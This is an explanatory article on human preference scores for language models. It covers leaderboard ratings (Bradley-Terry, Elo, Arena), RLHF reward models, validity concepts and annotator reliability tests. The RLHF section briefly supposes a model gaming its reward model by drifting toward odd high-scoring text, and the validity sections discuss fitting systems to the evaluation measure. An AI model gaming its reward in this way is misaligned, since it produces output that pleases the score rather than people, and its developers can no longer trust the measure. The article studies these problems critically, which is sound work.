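# Human preference as the standard for evaluating and training language models, and how to audit its validity

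## How human preference became the standard measure of language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, commonly rank their models, and partly train them, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. For example, a person might type "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and get two answers side by side, without being told which model wrote each. Answer A correctly explains in two sentences that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer, and that the tree makes most of its red pigment in autumn. Answer B is longer, warmer and neatly bulleted, but it wrongly states that the red pigment was also there all summer. The person reads both, prefers B and clicks the button for it.

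That click is a preference score, meaning a single overall judgement of an output, given either as a rating or as a choice between two outputs. The person who made it is an annotator, a term that here covers paid workers, experts and volunteer voters. Very little of the judgement is recorded. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public collection of such votes, codes each one as 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. A win is coded as 1 whether the voter noticed the mistake about the red pigment and forgave it or never noticed it.

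A leaderboard operator can pool the click with thousands of others to compute a score for every model, which raises the score of the model behind answer B a little. A developer can also use the same click as training data, so that the next version of some model writes answers slightly more like B.

### From votes to a ranking

Annotators can also rate answers one at a time, say from 1 to 5. Unlike a choice between two answers, ratings can show that both are poor, as when each gets a 2. But ratings from different annotators are comparable only if they use the scale the same way, and one person's 3 can be another's 4. Choosing between two outputs avoids that problem but doesn't record how much better the preferred one is. The two formats can also be combined. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave annotators two outputs at a time but collected a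 separate 1-to-5 rating for each, because an earlier study had found that annotators agree most when they see several outputs together and score each on an absolute scale.

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns many pairwise choices into one strength number per language model. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the probability that a voter picks A is

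$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 400 is a convention from chess. It makes a gap of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one, or a 91% expected win rate. For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 gives 64%. For a gap of 15 points, the same arithmetic gives about 52%, barely better than a coin flip. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. A rating of 1,500 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a model could rank first even if every model on the leaderboard, including that one, got the leaf question wrong.

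Software fits the ratings by finding the numbers that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. With only two models and 100 votes split 64 to 36, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. The method is more useful with many models, because the formula also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and voters should pick A over C 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that the models can be ranked on a single scale. One number per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which could easily happen if voters care about accuracy in one pairing and charm in another.

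The best-known leaderboard of this kind did not start with Bradley-Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of a site that a research group at UC Berkeley ran for volunteer voters, used the Elo system from competitive chess. Elo has the same win-probability formula but updates the ratings after every game:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual result, $E_A$ is the expected one, and $K$ sets how far a single game can move a rating. With $K$ at 10, a favourite with a 64% expected win rate gains 3.6 points for winning and loses 6.4 for losing. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits chess players because they may be improving. But most language models have fixed weights and do not improve from one day to the next, and a leaderboard operator has the complete history of votes on file.

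In a December 2023 update, LMSYS switched *Chatbot Arena* from Elo scores to the Bradley-Terry model. The new method treated each language model's strength as fixed, ignored the order of the votes, and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The rankings hardly changed, but the uncertainty estimates improved because the intervals around the Elo scores had been too wide.

The ratings assumed that a model's strength was fixed, but companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June. Rated separately, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies a 57% win rate for the March version over its replacement. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the voters or their prompts had changed over the summer, the March version had never faced the models that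 arrived after July, or people did prefer it. LMSYS could not tell from the ratings alone which explanation was right, and it put the March version back online to collect new votes.

### From votes to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses people's votes, in this case to train a language model to score highly on a reward model. The reward model is trained on those votes to predict which output people would prefer. The procedure has three steps.

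Developers first have a language model write several answers to the same prompt, and annotators pick the one they prefer or rank them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI project that made the method famous, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise choices, since a ranking of four answers contains six and a ranking of nine contains 36.

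The next step is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r$. The formula that links those numbers to human choices is Bradley-Terry again, only with strengths that belong to individual answers instead of whole models, and on a different scale:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose an untrained reward model gives answer A about the leaves a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.9. These scores imply a 43% chance that the annotator picks B. Because the annotator did pick B, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model's weights to make that choice more probable. The scores might move to 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, which raises the chance to 62%. Training reduces the negative logarithm of this probability, which falls from 0.85 to 0.47 in this example. After tens of thousands of such adjustments, the reward model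 can score answers that no person has read. This is useful because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a reward model can score millions of answers.

In the last step developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If developers pushed only for the score, the language model would drift towards odd text that scores well and that nobody would want to read. They therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

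$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model as it was before this step. The logarithm grows when the new model gives an answer a much higher probability than the old one did, and $\beta$ sets the price of that departure. No person looks at the answers while this is going on. Whatever the annotators rewarded when they made their choices, including a weakness for bullet points, reaches the language model through the reward model's predictions. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains on the choices directly, but it rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

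### Why developers adopted it

Before preference scores became standard, researchers mostly evaluated generated text by comparing it with a human-written reference, often by counting shared words. This works tolerably for translation but badly for the question about the leaves, which has hundreds of good answers with few words in common. LMSYS said it asked people mainly because it is very hard to write a program that judges the quality of replies to open-ended questions.

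Models then began to write text that people preferred to the references. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the three steps above to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate references, the figure was 43%. When the output is better than the reference, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference penalises improvement. Three years later, Hosking and colleagues found that annotators also preferred models' outputs to the reference texts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Professionals had written some of those references.

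Comparing is also easier than writing. Few people can write a good summary of a legal judgment in five minutes, but many more can read two summaries and say which is clearer, so annotators can supervise work that they could not produce. They may not be able to tell which summary is more accurate, though, because that requires reading the judgment. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT on human feedback covering tens of thousands of prompts. The annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method later that year.

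A fixed benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, stops separating the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Its questions are also on the public web, so they can leak into the training data of the models it is supposed to test. A leaderboard of live votes has neither problem in the same form, because voters bring new prompts and models compete with one another, so there is no maximum score. LMSYS also wanted a system that could handle more models than anyone could compare pair by pair, place a new model after fairly few trials, and produce a single ranking, and Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings meet all three requirements.

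A developer who trains on preference and reports results in preference also has a single target, one kind of data to buy and a result that any journalist can understand. A more principled argument, and probably the best one for the whole practice, is that an assistant exists for the people who use it. A blind choice by one of those people, on a question they actually had, is therefore more direct evidence of what serves them than an exam that researchers wrote. Hosking and colleagues, who are critics, accept that the simplicity of a single score is appealing, but they object that it hides why an annotator preferred one response, including any trade-offs that went into the choice.

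### Arena in 2026

LMSYS published the first Chatbot Arena ranking in May 2023, after about a week of voting, with 4,700 votes and nine models. Vicuna-13B, a model made by LMSYS, ranked first. By that December, the site had more than 130,000 votes. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputed several of the site's rules but still called it the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with enormous influence over the media, industry and academia.

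The site began as a research project under UC Berkeley and LMSYS, according to LMArena, and has since become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and in September started selling evaluations to enterprises and AI labs, including labs whose models it ranks. In January 2026, Reuters reported that it had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and later that month LMArena shortened its name to Arena. Arena (2026) announced in June that it had more than 10 million monthly users and an annualised revenue of $100 million, a figure that projects recent income over a full year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, pointed out that this income is not recurring, because customers pay for what they consume. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $3.1 billion in October.

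On 22 November 2026 the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place and 15 more than the models in third and fourth. By the formula above, voters should prefer it to the third-placed model 52% of the time, and to the fifteenth-placed model, which had 1,493 points, only 55% of the time. To distinguish a 52% win rate from 50% with the usual 95% confidence, an operator needs about 2,000 direct votes between the two models. But 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, and if all the votes on the leaderboard were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100. The ranking therefore relies heavily on indirect comparisons, and so on the assumption that one number per model is enough.

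Published totals for Arena's votes differ, and they are counts of different things. LMArena (2026) reported 50 million in January and Arena reported 82 million in June, while the text leaderboard showed 9.2 million in November. An older copy of that leaderboard, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), showed 1.3 million.

| Date | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | over 3 million | Votes on the whole platform since its launch (Arena) |
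| October 2025 | 1,324,542 | Text votes for 258 models, apparently in one category of prompts (LMArena) |
| January 2026 | 50 million | Votes since May 2025 on text, vision, web development, search, video and images (LMArena) |
| June 2026 | over 82 million | Votes by all users, with no breakdown (Arena) |
| June 2026 | over 10 million | "Evaluations", with no definition (Constantin) |
| November 2026 | 9,241,799 | Votes on the text leaderboard (Arena) |

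The press figure of 10 million is hard to reconcile with the company's figure of 82 million, and may be a confusion with the number of monthly users. The 9.2 million figure is the one to use for judging the text ranking, though it too depends on rules that change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. Since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes in its rankings, excluding those that users skip.

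Arena (2026) also used 5 million of its votes, together with scores from written criteria, to train image generators. One of these, FLUX.2-dev, then rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, so votes from the same site both shaped the model and measured its improvement. Arena has also added style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, and automated scores for qualities such as factual accuracy, so its staff evidently do not consider raw votes a sufficient measure.

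### Four terms from measurement

A bathroom scale illustrates the terms needed to discuss whether such a score can be trusted. Suppose someone on a diet weighs themselves every morning to find out whether they are losing fat. Body fat is the construct, the property they want to measure. If they step on the scale three times in a row and read 80.2 kilograms each time, the scale has high reliability, because repeating the measurement gives the same result.

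Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. The dieter uses the scale to track fat, but the scale also responds to water, and a salty dinner can add a kilogram overnight without adding any fat. Water is a confound, meaning something other than the construct that changes the reading. A scale can therefore be perfectly reliable and still mislead about fat. But an unreliable scale that read 76, then 83, then 79 within a minute would be no use for measuring fat or anything else. Validity also depends on what the reading is for, so the same scale that misleads the dieter can work well for weighing a suitcase.

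The same terms apply to the vote about the autumn leaves. The vote is reliable if that person, or another one, would choose B again next week. If the construct is factual accuracy, the vote went to the wrong answer, and the warm tone and bullet points are likely confounds. The vote is highly valid if the construct is instead which answer this person enjoyed reading, because the tone and bullet points are part of what they were voting on.

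## Deciding what a preference score is supposed to show

The claim "people preferred answer B" is too vague for an auditor to test. It could mean that voters liked B when they read it, that B is the better answer, that B served them well later, or that B reflects their values.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this kind of ambiguity to a missing step. Social scientists who measure something abstract, such as democracy or media bias, first define explicitly what they will observe, and then choose their instruments, such as annotators, guidelines and scoring rules. Machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what the numbers measure. For example, they may ask voters which of two answers is better without defining "better". Writing the definition down first also lets more people argue about it. A biology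 teacher can argue about whether an explanation that gets the red pigment wrong can count as helpful without understanding the Bradley-Terry model.

### Four readings of a vote

The claim that people liked B in the moment is the easiest to support with the data. A click records almost exactly that, provided that voters did not know which model wrote which answer and would choose the same way again. An operator who wants to generalise to all users also needs voters who resemble those users.

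To claim that B is the better answer, an evaluator needs a definition of "better" and a standard other than the vote. In the leaves example, a botanist could check each statement. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, a paper on search engines and question-answering systems, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) separate properties of an output from properties of a user's experience. Users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which of the two to measure. Thomas and colleagues want a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently, and they have often found it helpful to start with examples of bad answers. The choice of annotator depends on the definition. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, judging clinical safety often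 requires domain experts, because other people miss subtle but dangerous errors, while end users may be better judges of satisfaction.

It takes time to show that B served people later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked participants to rate their conversations with a language model and to rate them again an average of 44 hours later. It obtained both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Some participants revised their judgement after running the code or trying the advice. *RLHS* (2025) compressed the delay into one session. Participants decided whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction, learned about the consequences and then rated their satisfaction again.

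A second rating is still an opinion, though, and someone who never discovers the mistake about the pigment will be satisfied both times. A better design would randomly assign 200 students to use the model behind A or the model behind B, then give them all a biology quiz a week later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains what such a trial can establish. The trial can show that access to one model caused a difference in quiz scores among those students, but it can't by itself show why, or whether the difference would hold for other students or the next version of the model.

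The claim that B reflects people's values is the hardest to support. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people often answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever they happened to notice. For example, one annotator scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and 54 on a 100-point scale, possibly because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A judgement is more likely to reflect a genuine value if the person repeats it later and under different wording, if it fits their related attitudes, and if it helps predict what they do.

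The vote about the leaves lacks all of this. A voter who did not notice the mistake did not even choose warmth over accuracy, because they did not know there was a choice to make.

### Kinds of validity evidence

Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence that an auditor can use to evaluate the chosen claim, and illustrate them with the measurement of text that demeans social groups. The weakest is face validity, which means only that the measure looks reasonable. Five of the other six matter most for preference scores.

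Content validity is how well a measurement covers the important parts of its construct. Suppose a developer defines helpfulness as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and gives annotators one minute to compare two answers about drug doses. The annotators can judge clarity, but without a reference book most of them cannot judge accuracy. The score will mostly reflect clarity even if the instructions mention all three.

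Coverage also suffers when annotators understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Averaging their scores mixes different constructs under one label. Asking each person the same question twice will not expose the problem, since all three may apply their own meaning consistently. An auditor has to interview annotators about what they took the word to mean, or look for items on which groups disagree even though their members otherwise judge alike.

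Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If a leaderboard operator presents votes on programming questions as a measure of working code, the ranking should resemble one based on whether the code passes its tests. Economists have long relied on such comparisons when they survey people about the value of things with no market price, such as a cleaner river. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave one such survey to six language models, which had to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at a given annual tax. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When Alexander and Kling asked instead for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ran from only $575 to $1,650, even though this household was richer. At least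 one of the two formats was therefore not measuring what the policy was worth. An auditor can run the same test on human annotators by having them choose between two answers and, separately, rate each one.

Two measures can agree because both depend on the same irrelevant feature, so their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a relevance score for search results that matches what people click on. The score and the clicks may both depend on key terms in a page's title rather than on relevance. Similarly, two panels of annotators who like long answers will agree with each other whether or not the long answers are better. If two measures disagree, that alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

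A measure has discriminant validity if it is independent of measures of other things. Wallach and colleagues mention mathematics benchmarks on which models' scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. For preference scores, the obvious things to check are length, formatting and tone. A correlation with length does not by itself show that the scores are invalid, because longer answers may be more complete.

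An auditor can find out what a score measures by deliberately changing outputs. Thomas and colleagues recommend controlled degradations, in which an evaluator makes an output worse in one known way and checks whether the score changes. For example, an auditor could copy the correct answer about the leaves and insert only the mistake about the red pigment. If the score measures accuracy, it should fall. It should stay the same if the auditor adds only bullet points to the correct answer. The auditor can also vary the size of the error to find out how bad it must be before annotators react.

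This approach requires only a prediction about what should change the judgement, not a true answer. In the water-quality survey, a policy covering a whole region should be worth at least as much as one covering only the local part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional policy below the local one in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score. Passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. By one set of estimates, these two models valued the policies at about four and six times the average human figure.

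Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts outcomes outside the measurement, such as whether a student passes the quiz or a programmer keeps the code. The early web rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, failed to predict the value of hyperlinks. Teams tested whether data about hyperlinks improved results and concluded that it was at best no help, but hyperlinks are extremely useful in real web search. According to Thomas and colleagues, the evaluation's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent how people used the web. For the same reason, a leaderboard whose voters mostly type short test questions could mislead a company that needs help with long documents.

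The effects of using a score also count as evidence about its validity, which is called consequential validity. They include effects on annotators, on groups the definition leaves out, and on the systems developers go on to build. In 2024, Clarke and Dietz knew that a TREC evaluation was using a particular automated grader. They submitted a system that reordered its results using that grader's output, and it rated well. Developers who train on preference could similarly fit their systems to the measure used to evaluate them, even without intending to game it.

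### Which checks researchers report

Two reviews give a fair idea of current practice in research papers. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the agreed labels about as well as human annotators matched one another.

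Both reviews count only what papers report, so a team that ran attention checks but did not mention them counts as having run none. Neither review covers AI companies' internal evaluations.

| Check | What it can reveal | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Whether different people give the same judgement | 46% of papers (Mei and colleagues) |
| Error bars or confidence intervals | How much of a result could be chance | About 10% of papers (Mei and colleagues) |
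| Attention checks and other data filtering | Whether annotators read the material | About 6% of papers (Mei and colleagues) |
| Annotator training | Whether annotators practised before they started | 18.7% of tasks (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) |
| Repeated items | Whether one person gives the same judgement twice | No separate count; RLHF datasets typically lack them (Ghafouri and colleagues) |
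| Reworded items | Whether wording changes the judgement | No separate count; RLHF datasets typically lack them (Ghafouri and colleagues) |
| Tests of shared interpretation | Whether "helpful" means the same to everyone | No count; RLHF datasets typically lack the data for them (Ghafouri and colleagues) |
| Independent ground truth | Whether preferred answers are also correct | No separate count |
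| Manipulated outputs | Which property of an answer moved the judgement | No count |

Agreement is the only check in the table that is close to common. Researchers know about attention checks and confidence intervals, but few papers report them. The checks in the bottom two rows are probably rare too, though this is an inference, not a count. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) offers a hint from a neighbouring field. It reviewed benchmark papers and found that 160 compared their results with those on similar benchmarks, while 294 did not.

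The missing confidence intervals matter because the studies are small. Among papers that reported these details, Mei and colleagues found a median of three annotators and 170 judged samples. If each sample yields one choice between two models, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so two equally preferred models could easily produce a 55% win rate. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to calculate how many samples were needed to detect a difference of a given size.

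The papers were no better at defining the qualities they asked people to judge. Only about half gave any reason for choosing those qualities, and about half included instructions for annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues applied a stricter test and found that only 34.1% of tasks could be repeated from the released guidelines. They also found that studies evaluating models reported less about their annotators and quality control than studies building datasets, although a paper's main claim often depends on a model evaluation.

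Fuller reporting would help, and most reformers ask for it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations and related items from 52 studies of AI evaluation and found that they focused much more on disclosure than on how to carry out the measurement. But a paper could report all 20 details on Mei and colleagues' checklist without testing whether people preferred the correct answers.

### When user choice is the goal

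A defender of preference scores can reply that most of this is beside the point. A chatbot is a consumer product, and the goal is to make what its users choose. If thousands of them prefer B, a researcher who overrules them is only substituting one person's taste for theirs. Communicating well is also part of quality. A correct explanation does little for a reader who gives up halfway through, and B's warm tone and tidy bullets may be why someone finished reading about leaves. On this view, an auditor who treats tone as a confound discards part of what makes an answer good.

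In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that when end users need to agree with a model's decisions, as when it flags toxic comments or picks out the main points of a meeting, developers should train and evaluate it on those users' preferences. No set of guidelines can fully define a good meeting summary, and reasonable people will disagree about what makes one good. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to make their annotators agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a mistake few viewers would have made.

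The defence succeeds for the claim that people liked an answer. It also succeeds for a birthday poem or the tone of a difficult email, where the person asking is the best judge. But Kraus and Kroll limit their own argument. The other end of their scale holds tasks with one true answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is just error. The question of when a tree makes its red pigment belongs near that end, so a large majority for B would not make B correct.

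What a preference score can show depends largely on whether users can check what they are told. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know enough to check the answer. Economists call products of this second kind credence goods. Car repairs are the standard example, since a customer may never learn whether the new part was necessary. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction for chatbots, arguing that user satisfaction may be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness but an invalid measure of factual accuracy.

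The defender can reasonably answer that users learn and will leave a model that keeps giving them broken formulas. The revised ratings in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* show that such learning can happen within days. But this supports measuring later choices, and leaderboard voters normally choose before trying anything out. Such learning also does little for someone who never discovers that their belief about leaves is wrong.

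A leaderboard vote differs from a consumer's choice because the voter pays nothing and commits to nothing. Economists who use surveys ask whether stated values match real payments and whether respondents believe their answers matter. Anyone who wants a preference score to reflect consumer choice should likewise look for evidence that votes predict which assistant people keep using or pay for.

An auditor could also test the defence by telling voters about the mistake and asking them again. Some might stay with B because they care more about a friendly explanation than about when the tree makes its red pigment. The defence would cover their preference, which would now be informed. If most voters switched to A, the original votes would have depended on a false belief about the answer.

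## Testing whether annotators give stable answers

An auditor should first check that annotators read what they judge and would judge it the same way again, because unreliable votes are of little use.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right. An operator might pair a real answer to a question about autumn leaves with a soup recipe, then discard the work of annotators who choose the recipe. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal details, removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete answer pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

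Attention checks catch people who click at random, but not those who would notice an obviously bad answer yet skim two plausible ones. Many annotators skim. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred the text on the screen so that 300 participants had to reveal it with the mouse as they read. Three participants judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They rarely skipped the opening of an answer but skipped more words as it went on. On average, they skipped 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. In 54% of trials they reread some of the text, most often in the answer they ended up choosing.

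A fairly careful annotator could miss the mistake about the red pigment if it is in B's last bullet point. But people may read an ordinary page differently, because reading through a small moving window is unnatural and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

### Agreement between annotators

Studies that check reliability usually measure whether different annotators give the same answer. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they do, and it makes annotators look more reliable than they are. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, removes the agreement expected by chance:

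$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, calculated from how often each annotator uses each option. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If two annotators each pick A half the time and agree on 72 of 100 pairs, kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles rating scales and missing answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong.

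Preference data often fall well short of 0.6. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, has about 160,000 training pairs of chatbot answers, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. When de Langis and colleagues collected new judgements on part of it, 59% matched the original labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a 56.1% match in a similar exercise. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one annotator with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), at nearly 80% for annotators who could choose A, B or a tie, and in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), at 72.1%.

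Some studies with three annotators report how often all three agreed, which is hard to compare with these figures. In *PADMÉ* (2026), all three agreed on 77 of 150 pairs, but three people tossing coins would all agree a quarter of the time. When all three agree, there are three agreeing pairs of annotators, and when they split two to one, there is one, so two annotators agreed 68% of the time on average. *SocialArena* (2026) described all three agreeing 39% of the time as a high level of consistency, because random guessing among its four options would give only 6%. The same conversion gives an average of 57% agreement between two annotators.

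| Data | Agreement between two judgements | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| TaP | nearly 80% | not given |
| Rubric-Calibrated Preferences | 72.1% | 0.42 |
| PADMÉ | 68%* | 0.35 |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.26* |
| SocialArena | 57%* | 0.42* |
| HH-RLHF, Wu's participants and original labels | 56.1% | 0.12* |

The starred figures are calculated from the published ones, assuming that guesses would be spread evenly over the options. SocialArena's raw figure is lower than HH-RLHF's, but its corrected figure is higher because chance agreement is less likely with four options than with two.

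Kappa can also mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but that was also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa was 0. Similarly, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on a rare chatbot behaviour, but alpha was 0.101. An auditor should report the percentage agreement, the chance-corrected score, and how often annotators used each option. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) advises treating agreement as a context-dependent sign of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

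High agreement doesn't make a verdict correct, because annotators can all make the same mistake. Low agreement doesn't prove they were careless, either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements in two datasets by cause and found that people differed over answer length, layout, whether a refusal was acceptable, and taste. Demographic groups may also differ. Two people who disagree may each give the same answer every time, and the only way to find out is to ask each of them the same question again.

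### The repeat test

For a repeat test, an auditor shows annotators some of the same pairs again, hides their first answers and counts the matches. Suppose they guess on a share $g$ of the pairs and answer the rest consistently. The guesses will match half the time by luck, so

$$\text{repeat agreement} = (1 - g) + \frac{g}{2} = 1 - \frac{g}{2}$$

If 80 of 100 answers match, $g/2$ is 0.2, so the annotators guessed on 40 pairs, and their answers matched by chance on 20 of those.

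This assumes that annotators do not remember their first answer. If they do, they can repeat a guess, and the true share of guesses is higher than 40%. The formula also assumes that annotators are either certain about a pair or purely guessing. If they instead had a weak preference on every pair, and picked their favourite 89% of the time, their answers would also match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A weak preference is much better than none. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by repeating each pair several times, because if annotators were guessing on some pairs and certain about the rest, only the guessed pairs would produce mismatches.

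Repeat tests on preference data are rare, and the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is small. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. By the formula, this implies that they guessed on 64% of pairs. This estimate is probably too high, because participants could also say "about the same", and a switch to that option counted as a mismatch. If guesses spread evenly over the five options, the estimate falls to 53%. That is still high for pairs that a language model had selected because the two answers differed substantially.

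Participants who had first called an answer "much better" kept that preference 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points.

Asking narrower questions doesn't necessarily fix this. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators made two passes labelling specific errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding wording but only 0.19 for missing names, with a few dozen cases of each.

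### From no opinion to a genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion. Philip Converse described them in 1964 after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Constructed preferences, which are opinions formed on the spot, are in the middle because they carry some information but can change with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues treat misreadings of the task separately, as measurement artifacts.

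They looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same model's identical reply to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. They read each case and classified it.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
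| Constructed preference | 14 | A request for a short story, answered with cookbook advice | 100, 50 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there!" are hard to explain as an opinion, but they may have followed different earlier conversations, because the search matched only the prompt, the reply and the model. The classification is also partly circular, because generic content, such as greetings and thanks, was one of the reasons for calling something a non-attitude. All 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

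The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, since Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimates conflict. They counted 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM as inconsistent in their main analysis, but 54.9% of 43,933 in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. The larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which annotators should score differently.

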